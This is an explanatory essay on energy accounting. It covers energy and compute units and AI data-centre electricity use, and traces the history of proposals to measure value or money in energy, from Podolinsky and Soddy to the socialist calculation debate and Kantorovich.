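# Energy accounting schemes and their lessons for governing computing power and electricity

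## What energy accounting is and what it is asked to do

Energy accounting is the recording of production, consumption or entitlements in units of energy instead of money. A factory manager who adds up energy meter readings practises a modest form of it. Since the 1880s, scientists, engineers and planners have proposed it for very different purposes, from checking whether a power source yields more energy than it consumes to replacing the price system. The growth of artificial intelligence (AI) has renewed interest in the idea because engineers can measure the electricity AI uses and count the calculations it performs. Can a society use these measurements to work out how much AI takes from everyone else, and to help decide how much it may take?

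Some of this accounting has already been done. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), estimates that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and projects that they will use about 950 in 2030, which would be around 3% of world demand. For comparison, the United States used about 4,200 terawatt-hours for all purposes in 2025, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Use of electricity*. The IEA's totals cover every data centre, including those that store photographs and process payments. AI-focused centres are growing faster, and the agency expects their consumption to triple over the same five years. Interpreting these figures correctly requires knowing what the units mean, and people often confuse them.

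### Energy and power

The joule is the standard scientific unit of energy, roughly what it takes to lift a small apple by one metre. Power is the rate at which something uses energy, and it is measured in watts. One watt is one joule per second, and a kilowatt is a thousand watts. If energy were water, it would be measured in litres and power in litres per minute. A kilowatt-hour is the energy that a one-kilowatt appliance uses in an hour, or 3.6 million joules. In an example from the EIA's *Measuring electricity*, a 40-watt bulb that burns for five hours uses 200 watt-hours, or 0.2 kilowatt-hours.

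The engineers' association IEEE explains that manufacturers rate generators and transformers in kilowatts or megawatts, because a machine can handle only so much power at any moment, while fuel purchases and household bills are in kilowatt-hours, because they concern the total energy supplied. Dividing energy by time gives average power. The 485 terawatt-hours of 2025 (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours) amount to an average draw of about 55 gigawatts, or 55 million kilowatts, over the year.

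The difference matters for households. The average US residential customer used 865 kilowatt-hours a month in 2024, an average draw of about 1.2 kilowatts, according to the EIA's *Residential electric bills in Hawaii and Connecticut are twice those in New Mexico, Utah* (2025). In meter data from 11,940 US homes, a home's highest demand over any 15 minutes averaged 9.7 kilowatts, about eight times that draw, according to Less and Walker's *Characterizing peak electricity demand for U.S. households* (2026). Heating equipment and car charging accounted for most of the peak. The homes were a convenience sample, so the exact ratio may differ for US homes as a whole.

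Now suppose that a thousand such homes depend on a single 1.5-megawatt power plant, with no battery and no line to the next town. The plant can generate about 13.1 million kilowatt-hours a year, and the homes need only 10.4 million. The plant does not have to supply 9.7 megawatts, the sum of the homes' individual peaks, because those peaks come at different times. Engineers therefore look at the highest demand of the group as a whole, which *Effect of electric vehicles, heat pumps, and solar panels on low-voltage feeders* (2024) calls the "after diversity maximum demand". Even so, people come home, cook and turn up the heating at much the same time. *Household activities underlying residential electricity demand* (2025), from the Irish energy authority SEAI, attributes the evening strain on the grid largely to homes. If the thousand homes draw 3 kilowatts each at seven o'clock on a cold evening,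 they need 3 megawatts, twice what the plant can supply. The town then loses power despite its annual surplus, and the spare electricity from four in the morning would help only if it had been stored.

The same arithmetic applies to large customers. A data centre that draws a steady 100 megawatts uses 876 million kilowatt-hours in a year. A grid may have many times that much spare energy over the year and still be unable to supply another 100 megawatts in the hour when supply is tightest.

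### FLOP and chip-hours

Computation has its own version of the two units. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation, with a sign, an exponent and a string of significant digits. It is a convenient measure because these operations are among the basic steps that processors perform, though *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) raises the possibility that future AI systems will mostly use some other kind of arithmetic. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) treats computing power, or compute, as both a stock, measured in FLOP, and a flow, measured in FLOP per second. A machine that performs a quadrillion operations per second completes 86,400 quadrillion in a day. The abbreviations are easy to confuse, since many writers use "FLOPs" for the total and "FLOPS" for the rate.

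The chip-hour is cruder. It is one chip at work for one hour, and since most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), the usual name is GPU-hour. A FLOP is the same on any machine, whereas GPU-hours vary with the hardware but translate directly into time and cost, as *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) explains. To get from one to the other an analyst needs the chip's peak speed and its utilisation, the share of that speed which the chip reaches in practice:

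GPU-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

Utilisation is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. The training of Meta's large language model Llama 3.1 reached 38 to 43%.

*EngGPT2* (2026) gives enough detail about the training of another language model to show how loose the link can be. Training took about 250,000 GPU-hours, cost an estimated €500,000 at €2 per GPU-hour, and came to 5.7 × 10²² FLOP. That is a fifth of the roughly 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP the chips would have performed in the same hours at their peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second. In post-training, the final stage in which developers adjust a model's behaviour, the average GPU-hour produced well under half as many operations as the average for the whole run. If each chip drew 0.7 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling (an assumption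 for illustration), training used about 175,000 kilowatt-hours, as much as 17 average US homes use in a year.

The same piece of computing work can be measured in FLOP, GPU-hours, kilowatt-hours or euros, and the conversion rates between them change with the chip, the software and the year. None of the four measures how useful the model is. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data centres' demand for electricity rose by 17% that year, even as the energy needed for each AI task fell rapidly. Estimating the growth in AI use from electricity demand would therefore have given too low a figure.

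### Why equal amounts of energy are not equally useful

A simple sum can mislead even when it counts only energy. Energy never disappears. A data centre gives off practically all the electricity it takes in as heat, so an account in joules balances, but the data centre has used up the energy's ability to do work. The economist Ernst Berndt (1978) points out in *Aggregate Energy, Efficiency and Productivity Measurement* that the air around us contains an enormous amount of energy but has very little capacity to heat a home or power a factory.

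Exergy is the most work that a source of energy could in theory do in given surroundings. All the energy in electricity is exergy. For heat, *The levelized cost of exergy* (Kocher, Rajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the exergy fraction as 1 − T₀/T, where T is the temperature of the heat and T₀ that of the surroundings, both in kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). With surroundings at 25 °C, steam heat at 150 °C is about 30% exergy, and heat at 41 °C, the temperature of a warm bath, is about 5%. Bathwater heat cannot run a chip directly, and even in theory it would take about twenty kilowatt-hours of it to do the work of one kilowatt-hour of electricity.

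Comparing prices per unit of exergy instead of energy can change which source is cheaper. Kocher and colleagues modelled a simple solar collector, a pipe painted black, which supplies heat at 41 °C for less than one US cent per kilowatt-hour. Electricity from an efficient gas plant often costs around 6 cents. Per unit of exergy, however, the heat costs 17.7 cents, about three times as much as the electricity.

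National statistics have the same difficulty. A statistician can correctly count a kilowatt-hour of electricity either as the heat it would give off or as the heat of the fuel that a power station burned to make it. Berndt cites a power-station efficiency of 37.5% for the late 1970s, which makes the second figure 2.7 times the first.

Replacing energy with exergy would solve only part of this, since fuels also differ in weight, cleanliness, safety and ease of storage, and buyers pay for those qualities. Berndt shows that adding up heat content gives a sound economic total only if every form of energy costs the same per unit of heat and buyers can substitute any form for any other. One remedy is to weight each form by its relative price, so that a unit of electricity that costs five times as much as a unit of coal counts as five units of coal. Berndt considers this too rigid because it still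 assumes perfect substitution, and prefers an index that follows changes in spending on each fuel. Both methods rely on money prices, which is a problem for anyone who wanted energy accounting to do without them.

### Four jobs for a physical unit

People have asked energy units, and more recently units of compute, to do four different jobs:

- Measuring use: a utility reads a data centre's meter and records 73 million kilowatt-hours for the month.
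- Setting value: a planner rules that a jug which took ten kilowatt-hours to make is worth twice as much as one which took five.
- Serving as money: a shoemaker accepts a note for 50 kilowatt-hours and spends it at the baker's.
- Rationing: during a shortage a government allows each household 200 kilowatt-hours a month, whatever it would pay for more.

A scheme may succeed at one of these and fail at another. An accurate meter reading does not show whether a data centre's work was worth the electricity. Rationing can get a country through a bad winter even if nobody believes that energy is the source of value. It depends on measurement, because officials cannot enforce a limit that nobody can check, but it also requires deciding who comes first, which measurement cannot settle. Some uses require little of the unit. For a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal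 duties apply, a regulator needs to know only whether a model exceeds it.

Money is the most demanding of the four. Economists give it three functions: a unit of account, in which people state prices and debts; a means of payment; and a store of value, which keeps its worth until the holder wants to spend it. *What is money?*, from Spain's central bank, the Banco de España, requires all three at once. Even the first function alone makes trade much simpler. Barter among ten goods involves 45 exchange ratios, while a common unit needs only ten prices, according to *What is money*, from Germany's Bundesbank.

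A kilowatt-hour would work well as a unit of account but poorly as a store of value, because electricity is expensive to store. Energy money would therefore have to be a claim on somebody who promises to deliver energy later, and it would be only as good as that promise. The claim would also have to specify a delivery time, because a kilowatt-hour at four in the morning is very different from one at seven in the evening. Money works through acceptance rather than physical backing. The Bundesbank regards general acceptance as what matters, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), in *Money*, cites Turkey, which replaced a million old liras with one new lira in 2005. The new lira was money because people accepted it. By this standard, the energy certificate that the American Technocracy movement proposed in the 1930s as a personal entitlement to consume was never meant to be money, since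 its holder could neither transfer nor save it.

### Opportunity cost, price and quantity

How much AI takes from everyone else is a question of opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use that people give up when they use a resource. The opportunity cost of the same amount of electricity can vary enormously. A kilowatt-hour that a data centre draws on a windy night, when turbines would otherwise stand idle, takes almost nothing from others. During the seven o'clock peak, the same kilowatt-hour may mean that a factory loses a shift or a flat goes unheated. Economists call the corresponding figure in a planning calculation a shadow price, which is how much more of the goal a planner could reach with one more unit of the scarce resource.

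Energy is also only one of several scarce resources. Berndt gives the example of heating a building. The owner can burn less fuel by buying insulation and a better furnace, but each further saving requires more equipment, and reaching the theoretical minimum of fuel would cost an almost infinite sum. Someone who tried to minimise energy alone would waste labour and materials. An account of AI in kilowatt-hours similarly leaves out the chips, engineers and transformers, all of which have other uses.

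When a resource is scarce, a society can allocate it by price or by quantity. If it allocates by price, sellers raise the price until demand matches supply. Bids show how much buyers want the resource, but they also reflect how rich the buyers are, so a technology company can outbid a household whose need is greater. If it allocates by quantity, an authority decides who gets how much. This can protect people with little money, but the authority has to judge competing needs without bids to guide it, and applicants have a strong incentive to exaggerate.

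Many real arrangements mix the two. Researchers reporting to Citizens Advice, a British consumer charity, described the limits on household power in Italy, Spain and Portugal. Customers there typically choose from a set of capacity limits and pay more for a higher one, and in some markets the supply cuts out briefly if they exceed it. The limit is a fixed quantity, but each household chooses how high a limit to buy. It applies to power rather than total energy use because a main reason for having it is the load from air conditioners. A monthly allowance of kilowatt-hours would do much less to limit that load on a hot afternoon when everyone switches them on together.

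## Energy as the measure of wealth, 1880 to 1926

People could propose energy as a measure of wealth only after scientists discovered, in the middle of the nineteenth century, that heat, motion, food and fuel were forms of the same thing. In the 1840s James Joule and others worked out how much mechanical work equals a given amount of heat. Their results led to the first law of thermodynamics, that energy never disappears. Around 1850 Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson added the second law, that energy's capacity to do work declines.

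Scientists could now measure the energy of sunlight, wheat, horses, ploughmen and steam engines in the same units, and some began to study the economy in these terms, as *Energy-related Issues in Early Economic Literature* (Martinez-Alier, 1986) recounts. Joule told an audience in 1847 that the animal body, considered as an engine, did more work for its fuel than the best steam engine. Concern about coal supplies made the subject somewhat more urgent. The economist William Stanley Jevons had argued in 1865 that more efficient engines would increase coal consumption, and Clausius wrote in 1885 that people were treating the world's coal like a happy heir running through a legacy. The price of coal covered the cost of mining it but did not show how long supplies would last.

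### Podolinsky's farm accounts

Serhii Podolinsky, a Ukrainian doctor and socialist, published what seem to be the first accounts of energy returned per unit of energy spent, in articles from 1880 to 1883. Using French farm statistics from the 1870s, he compared the energy in a year's growth on four kinds of land with the work that people and horses did there. The figures below are from Martinez-Alier's summary. A kilocalorie is the "calorie" on food labels, and 860 kilocalories make a kilowatt-hour.

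| Land | Energy in the year's growth (thousand kcal per hectare) | Work done | Extra energy per unit of work, compared with natural pasture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 2,295 | none | – |
| Natural pasture | 6,375 | none | – |
| Sown pasture | 7,905 | 50 horse-hours, 80 man-hours | 41 |
| Wheat, with straw | 8,100 | 100 horse-hours, 200 man-hours | 22 |

The work on a hectare of sown pasture took 37,000 kilocalories and raised the yield by 1,530,000, or about 41 kilocalories for each one spent. Podolinsky concluded that farm labour increases the store of solar energy on Earth, whereas burning coal only depletes it.

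Podolinsky, who compared humanity to a steam engine that has to stoke its own boiler, then asked how much energy human work had to return. A human body turns about a fifth of its food energy into muscular work. He lowered the fraction to a tenth for society as a whole, because children, the old and the sick also eat and everyone needs more than food. Each unit of human work must therefore bring in at least ten units of energy, or the population goes short and may shrink.

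This survival condition is the most durable part of the work. The returns are much less reliable because they depend on what the sown field is compared with. If it is compared with forest instead of natural pasture, the same field returns about 150 units per unit of work. Hay also returns nearly twice as much as wheat, though people cannot eat hay. Podolinsky also left out the energy used for fertiliser and steam threshing, although he knew about both.

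Friedrich Engels raised the problem of missing inputs in letters to Karl Marx in December 1882. He wrote that the energy value of fertiliser would be hard to compute, and that of a needle, a screw or a hammer impossible. He concluded that economic relations could not be expressed in physical terms. Podolinsky, by contrast, wanted to reconcile physics with the labour theory of value, which holds that a good is worth the labour needed to make it. Scholars still disagree about how close he came. Martinez-Alier thinks he gave the theory a scientific basis that Marx and Engels failed to appreciate. Foster and Burkett (2004), in *Ecological Economics and Classical Marxism*, deny both that he offered them any plausible basis in thermodynamics and that they ignored him. Martínez Alier, Chertkovskaya and Franco (2026), in *Ecology and social energetics*, describe Marx's surviving notes on Podolinsky's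 work as fairly neutral.

An Austrian contemporary, Eduard Sacher, met a more basic difficulty in 1881 when he tried to state the value of a tonne of coal in energy, because he arrived at three different figures. A Prussian miner dug 198 tonnes a year, so each tonne took about 1,100 kilocalories of human work. Burning it released 6.5 million kilocalories. After losses, mostly in the steam engine, it could replace about 180,000 kilocalories of human labour. Sacher called these figures exchange value, absolute value and use value, respectively, and spent many pages explaining why actual prices differed from his energy values. He also conceded that neither the value of a work of art nor a skilled worker's wage could be calculated from the energy spent.

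### Ostwald, Weber and the loom

Wilhelm Ostwald, the German chemist who won the Nobel Prize in 1909, argued in a book published that year that culture advances as people gain control of more energy and convert it more efficiently. An oil lamp turned 2% of its energy into light and a gas lamp with an incandescent mantle 10%, so he counted the gas lamp as progress. Ostwald applied the same test to law, which saves energy that people would otherwise waste on fighting, and to language, where a universal tongue would save the effort of translation. His word for efficiency, *Güteverhältnis*, literally means something like "goodness proportion". Jon Mark Mikkelsen (1984), in *Translator's Note to "Energetic" Theories of Culture*, complains that such terms allowed Ostwald to slide from describing a process to approving of it.

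The sociologist Max Weber reviewed the book harshly within the year, in *"Energetic" Theories of Culture* (1909, translated 1984). He pointed out that a beautifully made table contains no more calories than a lump of wood of the same size. His best-known example compares all the energy behind machine-woven cloth with all the energy behind hand-woven cloth. The total for the machine-woven cloth includes the ancient sunlight stored in the coal, even the large part of it that the engine wastes. Weber thought it absurd to expect this comparison to favour the factory or to explain why the factory won. Competition depends on cost, which does not rise and fall with energy use.

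Energy efficiency is output per unit of energy. Economic efficiency takes in everything scarce, including workers' time, so the two can favor different methods. Suppose weaving a length of cloth takes ten hours and three kilowatt-hours of food on a hand loom, or half an hour and ten kilowatt-hours of coal on a power loom. The power loom uses more than three times the energy but saves nine and a half hours of wages, so any manufacturer will choose it where coal is cheap. Weber added that a device for turning sunlight into electricity could waste far more energy than a coal-fired steam engine and still displace it commercially.

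The example is weaker evidence than some people have taken it to be. Weber gave no figures for cloth, and the unqualified claim that hand weaving used less energy is Martinez-Alier's paraphrase. The claim may well be true if the weaver's energy input is counted as food alone, since Martinez-Alier puts the human body at about 20% efficiency and the steam engines of the time as low as 5%. But Sacher, who counted workers' clothing and housing as well as their food, put the worker's efficiency at 5%, the same as the low figure for steam engines. Counted that way, the weaver's advantage disappears, though including the energy used to mine the coal and build the mill could restore it.

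The power loom's success also does not show that the price of coal was right. Martinez-Alier objects that Weber never asked why coal was cheap. Buyers would pay less for it if they expected new seams or fuels to be found, or if they cared little about their great-grandchildren, and people not yet born could not bid. Weber did see that resources could run out. He criticised Ostwald for ignoring iron, copper and zinc, which industry scatters beyond recovery, however efficiently it uses energy. His argument refutes the claim that energy efficiency measures progress, but energy can still be studied as one of the things that shape an economy. Janet Stewart argues in *Sociology, Culture and Energy* that Weber's scorn is the main reason sociologists later neglected Ostwald altogether.

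### Soddy on wealth and debt

Frederick Soddy, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for 1921, took thermodynamics in another direction. Where Ostwald had used it to rank civilisations, Soddy used it to attack the financial system. He set out the argument in two London lectures in November 1921, published as *Cartesian Economics*, and developed it in *Wealth, Virtual Wealth and Debt* (1926, second edition 1933). It runs as follows:

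1. People live on a flow of energy, nearly all of it from the sun. Coal is old sunlight, and once someone has burned it, it is gone.
2. Physical wealth comes from that flow and decays. Food rots, houses fall into disrepair, and railways need constant spending just to stay as they are.
3. A debt is a claim on future wealth. It does not rot, and if the borrower does not pay the interest, it grows at a compound rate.
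4. A quantity that grows by a fixed percentage every year must eventually overtake one that decays, or one that grows only as fast as energy and knowledge permit. The claims then exceed the wealth available to meet them.

Economics from the Top Down's *Frederick Soddy's Debt Dynamics* (2020) illustrates this with Alice, who borrows $100,000 from a bank to buy 100 cows and makes no payments until the end of the loan. At 5% interest she would owe $432,000 after thirty years, or 432 cows at the original price. Her first cows would have died by then, so she would have had to breed replacements just to stay at 100, and her pasture limits how many more she can keep. Soddy's own example was a debt of £1 at 5.5%, which he said would become £1,024 in 125 years and more than a million pounds in 250. He had rounded the doubling time down to 12.5 years, which does not affect his point, but the correct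 figures are about £806 and £650,000.

A bigger weakness is that most debts do not behave like Alice's. If she paid her $5,000 of interest every year, her debt would stay at $100,000. Debt across a whole economy compounds only if lenders keep relending what they receive, and bankruptcies and inflation wipe out many claims. Soddy granted that debts had rarely compounded unchecked for long periods. His argument therefore shows that financial claims can outgrow the wealth behind them, and that nothing in the physical world makes wealth keep up, but not that claims will always outgrow wealth. Soddy also thought that growth could continue. He believed that knowledge was the real limit on wealth, and he pointed out that atoms held about a million times as much energy as the same weight of fuel, if anyone could learn to release it.

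Soddy mainly blamed the way banks create money. When a bank lends £1,000, it credits the borrower's account with money that did not exist before, and the borrower spends it on real goods. A lender normally goes without something until the loan is repaid. Here nobody has agreed to go without, and everyone else's money buys slightly less. The new money vanishes when the borrower repays, and Soddy complained that this expansion and contraction gave the country "a concertina instead of a currency".

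He used the term "virtual wealth" for the goods that people collectively do without because they choose to hold money instead. Someone with £50 in a drawer has given up £50 of goods and not yet claimed any in return. Added up over the whole population, these postponed claims are what give money its value, and Soddy thought that the benefit of issuing it belonged to the public. His main reforms followed from this:

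- Banks would hold a pound of state money for every pound in their customers' current accounts, and would lend only what savers had handed over for a fixed period.
- The state would issue all money. To begin with, it would cancel about £2,000 million of interest-bearing national debt and issue the same sum in new money to replace what the banks had created, which would save taxpayers £100 million a year in interest.
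- A statistical office would track average prices. The government would issue more money when prices fell and withdraw some through taxes or loans when they rose, much as a governor steadies a steam engine.

Soddy's pound would have kept its value against an average of the goods people consume, however much energy went into making them. None of his reforms involved notes denominated in kilowatt-hours. When the Technocracy movement, which had drawn on his ideas about wealth, proposed energy certificates, he wrote in 1933 that he did not understand the proposal. He used energy to explain what was wrong with the economy, but his remedies relied on banking law and price statistics. According to *Frederick Soddy's Contribution to Economic Thought*, from the reform group ERA, governments now routinely keep consumer price indices, which were part of his remedy, but many economists still consider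 his attack on banks' power to create money too radical.

### Ford's energy dollar

A few weeks after Soddy's lectures, on 4 December 1921, the New York Tribune reported that the car manufacturer Henry Ford wanted to replace gold with an "energy currency". A certain amount of energy exerted for one hour would equal one dollar. Ford was trying to take over an unfinished federal dam and two fertiliser plants at Muscle Shoals, on the Tennessee River in Alabama. He had just toured the region with the inventor Thomas Edison, as The Milledgeville News reported in *Henry Ford in the South* (1921). Ford planned to back the currency with the dam and the electricity it would generate.

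The value of that backing would have depended on whether holders could exchange their notes for electricity. If they could, a dollar would have been worth the price of a fixed amount of power. As engineers learned to generate power more cheaply, each dollar would have bought less bread, the kind of drift Soddy's price index was meant to prevent. A shopkeeper in New York would also have had little use for power in Alabama. Without a right to electricity, the notes would have been ordinary government money.

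Edison shared Ford's dislike of borrowing. The usual way to finish the dam was to sell bonds, which taxpayers would repay with interest. According to The Economic Realms, a blog on monetary reform, both men wanted the government to create the money instead and spend it on the works. They disagreed about what should back a currency. Edison's plan, published in 1922, was based on crops. Farmers would store produce in government warehouses and receive interest-free notes for half its average value, and the notes would be cancelled when the farmers repaid them. The amount of currency would rise and fall with the harvest.

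Ford's motives were partly antisemitic. In January 1923, when supporters were promoting him for president, The Spectator (1923) reported that his main appeal to voters was a plan to base money on "units of energy". It also reported that he wanted to abandon gold because he believed Jewish bankers controlled it. Soddy had made a similar remark in his 1921 lectures, but his arithmetic of debt does not depend on it.

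Congress adopted neither currency. It did debate Ford's bid for Muscle Shoals at length, but that bid was in ordinary dollars. He offered $5 million for a 99-year lease, according to the museum record *Henry Ford at Wilson Dam, near Muscle Shoals, Alabama, 1921*. The House of Representatives passed a bill to accept the offer. Time's *Muscle Shoals* reported that the Senate's agriculture committee was much less receptive, partly because other bidders seemed to be offering better terms. Opponents objected to private control of a public resource, and Senator George Norris hinted at a political bargain between Ford and President Calvin Coolidge. Ford withdrew his bid in 1924, which left the energy dollar without the dam that was supposed to back it.

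## Planning without prices and the objection to a single physical unit, 1919 to 1945

Ford's energy dollar would still have been money. Otto Neurath, an Austrian economist and philosopher, wanted a socialist economy to do without money, and he did not want energy to take its place. He proposed calculation in kind, in which planners keep separate accounts of tonnes of coal, days of labour and hectares of land and never combine them into one total. His proposal helped start the socialist calculation debate, a long dispute over whether anyone can plan a modern economy without prices. The main objection to valuing goods by their energy content comes from that debate.

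### Neurath and the war economy

Neurath took his model from war. He proposed "war economics" as a new discipline in 1913 and headed a research section at the Austrian war ministry during the First World War. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Economy* notes that Ludwig von Mises, later his best-known critic, briefly and reluctantly helped him there. Wartime governments cared about shells and bread and planned the production of both directly. Neurath thought a country could run its peacetime economy in much the same way, with people's welfare as the goal instead of victory.

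The engineer Josef Popper-Lynkeus had already attempted such a calculation in 1912. He listed the food, housing, clothing, health care and transport that 70 million Germans would need for a decent minimum, then calculated the labour and fuel required. He concluded that 7.2 million men and 4.64 million women could supply this by working seven to seven and a half hours a day. Men would serve for 13 years and women for 8. Everyone would receive the minimum in kind, while an ordinary market supplied luxuries. Neurath's plan was more radical because it had no such market. Neurath also left the statistical work to others, as Vianna Franco (2020) points out in *The Factual Nature of Resource Flow Accounting in the Calculation in Kind*.

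For each material, Neurath wanted two tables. One would record output, imports, exports, stocks and every use, and the other would list everything used to make it. With these, planners could check whether a plan was physically possible. To judge whether it was good, they would need statistics on how people lived, including what they ate, how long they worked and how often they fell ill. Experts would draw up several complete plans, and the people's representatives would choose among them.

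Neurath insisted on comparing whole plans because one change leads to others. A farmer who grows more oats has less time to drain swamps, and if he keeps fewer horses as a result, he will have less dung and pulling power for the next crop.

Neurath was just as firm that the plans should have no common unit. *Calculation in-Natura, from Neurath to Kantorovich* (Cockshott, 2008) reports that he rejected money, labour hours and kilowatt-hours. One reason was that a single total hides shortages. Two plans might each require 1,000 gigawatt-hours, although one of them needs twice as much copper as the country has. The other reason was that people's lives, including those of future generations, cannot be reduced to one number.

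In March 1919 the revolutionary government of Bavaria made Neurath president of its central planning office, which gave him a chance to try his ideas. The revolution soon collapsed, and he stood trial. A statement by Max Weber helped keep him out of prison, but he had to leave Germany.

### Moneyless accounting in Soviet Russia

Soviet Russia went much further towards a moneyless economy, partly because its money was collapsing. War and nationalisation had destroyed the tax base, so the government printed the money it needed. In 1920 it spent about 1.2 trillion roubles and issued new notes worth more than three-quarters of that sum, according to Nenovsky's *The Theory of the Emission Economy* (2020). *Money in the Early Years of the Soviet Union* reports that by early 1920 state enterprises were measuring their exchanges with each other in physical terms, and workers received more than 93%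 of their wages in kind.

Historians disagree about how far the Bolsheviks intended this. Many describe it as an emergency response to civil war and inflation. *War Communism: A Reexamination* argues from Lenin's writings that this view neglects the original aims of Marxian socialism. Leading Bolsheviks did expect money to disappear under communism, and some welcomed inflation as a weapon against the propertied classes.

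Planners still needed some way to compare products and decide where to invest. *Wheat, Time, Energy. Soviet Theories on the Elimination of Money 1917-1921* describes three proposals:

- Alexander Chayanov, an agricultural economist, suggested treating the whole country as one "grandiose natural economy", rather like a vast farm that consumes its own produce. Its accounts would be in kilograms, cubic metres and other natural units, and planners would compare the population's needs directly with what the country could produce.
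- Stanislav Strumilin and others wanted labour time as the common unit. Strumilin also built an early mathematical model for finding the plan with the greatest social benefit.
- M. N. Smit and S. Klepikov proposed measuring every product by the energy spent on making it. This was energy accounting in the full sense, at a time when Lenin was defining communism as Soviet power plus the electrification of the whole country.

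None of them replaced the rouble. Supporters of labour accounting could not overcome its practical difficulties, and the energy unit left no trace in Soviet economic thought. The New Economic Policy of 1921 brought back markets, which needed a stable currency. In July 1922 the government announced a gold-backed currency, the chervonets, as Siegelbaum recounts in *Currency Reform*.

A civil war would have damaged any economic system, so these years are a poor test of moneyless planning. They do show how a state can stop relying on money long before it has another way to decide what to produce. For example, it can give workers flour instead of roubles without knowing whether the country should build another flour mill.

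### Mises and the choice between water and coal

Mises published his attack on moneyless socialism in 1920. He admitted that people can often compare finished goods without calculating. A socialist government can decide whether it prefers 1,000 hectolitres of wine or 500 of oil, and a farmer living alone can choose between raising more cattle and doing more hunting. The difficulty arises with goods used to make other goods. Steel has thousands of possible uses, most of them many steps away from anything a consumer wants.

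His example was a choice between generating electricity from a river and mining more coal, with better equipment to use the coal's energy. Suppose each scheme would deliver 100 gigawatt-hours a year. The dam requires a huge amount of cement and a thousand builders for five years, but then needs very few workers. The coal scheme requires less cement, but it needs hundreds of miners and a steady supply of pit timber and railway wagons. Planners could record all of this accurately in Neurath's tables, but the tables would not show them which scheme required society to give up less. That depends on what else people could do with the cement, the miners and the wagons, and each of those other uses would have to be compared with its own alternatives.

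Counting energy would not settle the choice between the two schemes either, even though both produce energy. As in Weber's example of machine-woven cloth, the more energy-efficient option could be the wrong choice, for instance if the country urgently needed the dam's cement for houses.

In a market, the dam's builder can look up the price of cement. That price reflects what other users will pay, which depends on what their customers will pay. The builder multiplies the quantity of each input by its price, adds up the results and compares the two totals. Mises argued that such prices can arise only when independent owners buy and sell the means of production. If one state department delivers coal to another, the coal's owner does not change, so no real price can form.

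Mises thought labour hours were the only unit worth considering besides prices, but his objection to them applies equally to energy. He imagined two goods that each take ten hours of labour, including the labour needed to produce their raw material. One contains two units of a scarce material and the other only one. The goods count the same in labour hours, although the first uses up more of the scarce material. Similarly, two machines might each take ten kilowatt-hours to make while one contains twice as much copper.

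Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, answer the objection that labour accounting neglects scarce resources by replying that markets can neglect them too. When American farming spread west, the newest land was often the most fertile, so farmers had little financial reason to conserve the soil, and the Dust Bowl followed in the 1930s. They suggest charging industries that use up a resource for research into substitutes, and leaving some environmental questions to democratic debate. Their criticism of markets is fair, but with these proposals they also concede that labour hours cannot settle every question. A planner who relied on kilowatt-hours would have to concede the same.

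### Neurath's reply

Neurath objected to the demand for a single figure, but he never explained how planners should value cement. In 1928 he asked whether a society should protect its coal or its workers. A society that expects water power or solar heat to develop can burn coal freely and spare human effort, while one that fears its descendants will freeze may decide to save coal and work harder. Careful statistics can inform this choice, but people cannot make it by calculation alone. Neurath called the belief that everything can be calculated "pseudorationality".

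He also compared the planner to the captain of a battleship, who keeps track of his engines, guns, ammunition and food without knowing the price of any of them. The captain has no formula for how many torpedoes are worth one gun, yet nobody considers his decisions irrational. This comparison is less convincing, because the captain has one overriding goal and a fixed set of supplies. Someone else had to decide how to divide the country's steel between battleships and tractors, and that decision is much closer to the question Mises was asking.

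The two men disagreed less than they seemed to about ends that have no price. Mises wrote that anyone planning a power station at a waterfall must also consider the waterfall's beauty, which money cannot measure. Suppose the station would earn 10 million crowns more than it cost but would drive away tourists who bring in 3 million. Saving the waterfall then costs 7 million crowns, and people must decide whether its beauty is worth that much to them. *Commensurability and beyond* (Greenwood 2006) defends this reading, in which prices inform a decision that still requires judgement.

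Greenwood concludes that Neurath was right to ask how an economy should take account of things without a price, but that he did not adequately explain how to value the means of production. By the time he was in exile from Nazi-ruled Austria, Neurath had narrowed his claim and mainly argued that societies need calculation in kind for some decisions, whether or not they also use money.

### Lange's accounting prices

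The economist Oskar Lange offered a different reply in 1938. He accepted that planners need prices but denied that they need a market in machines and raw materials to find them. A planning board could set an accounting price for every input and tell factory managers to treat it as fixed. Each manager would choose the cheapest way to produce at those prices, and would expand output until one more unit cost as much to make as it sold for. If factories asked for 120 gigawatt-hours of electricity and power stations could supply only 100, the board would raise the price of electricity. If stocks of a good piled up, it would lower that good's price. The board would keep adjusting prices until supply matched demand for everything.

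According to Cottrell and Cockshott, prominent economists in the early post-war period thought that Lange had won the debate, because he had shown how a socialist state could find the right prices without solving millions of equations in advance. They contrast this view with that of later writers, above all Don Lavoie in 1985, who replied that Lange's procedure finds prices for a given set of techniques and wants, whereas Mises was concerned with an economy in which both keep changing. By the time the board had found the right price for electricity, that price might be out of date. Mises regarded the return of prices and competition to socialist plans as an admission of defeat.

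Lange did show that useful prices could, in principle, come from a source other than private owners. But his system does not support a fixed energy unit, because his planning board would change the price of a kilowatt-hour whenever electricity became scarcer or more plentiful, even though its energy content would stay the same.

### Kantorovich and the shadow price

In 1939 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich found a way to calculate the best plan directly from physical data. The problem had come up in the plywood industry, and one of his examples concerns a factory that needs equal numbers of two parts, X and Y. It has three groups of machines:

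| Machines | If they make only X (per hour) | If they make only Y (per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| Three milling machines | 30 | 60 |
| Three turret lathes | 60 | 90 |
| One automatic lathe | 30 | 80 |

If each group of machines makes equal numbers of both parts, the factory produces 77 pairs an hour. Kantorovich instead gave each group the part it was relatively better at making. Each Y made means three-eighths of an X lost on the automatic lathe and two-thirds lost on the turret lathes, so the automatic lathe should make only Y and the turret lathes only X. The milling machines split their time between the two parts to keep the numbers equal. Output rises to 86 pairs an hour with the same machines, and the calculation involves no money.

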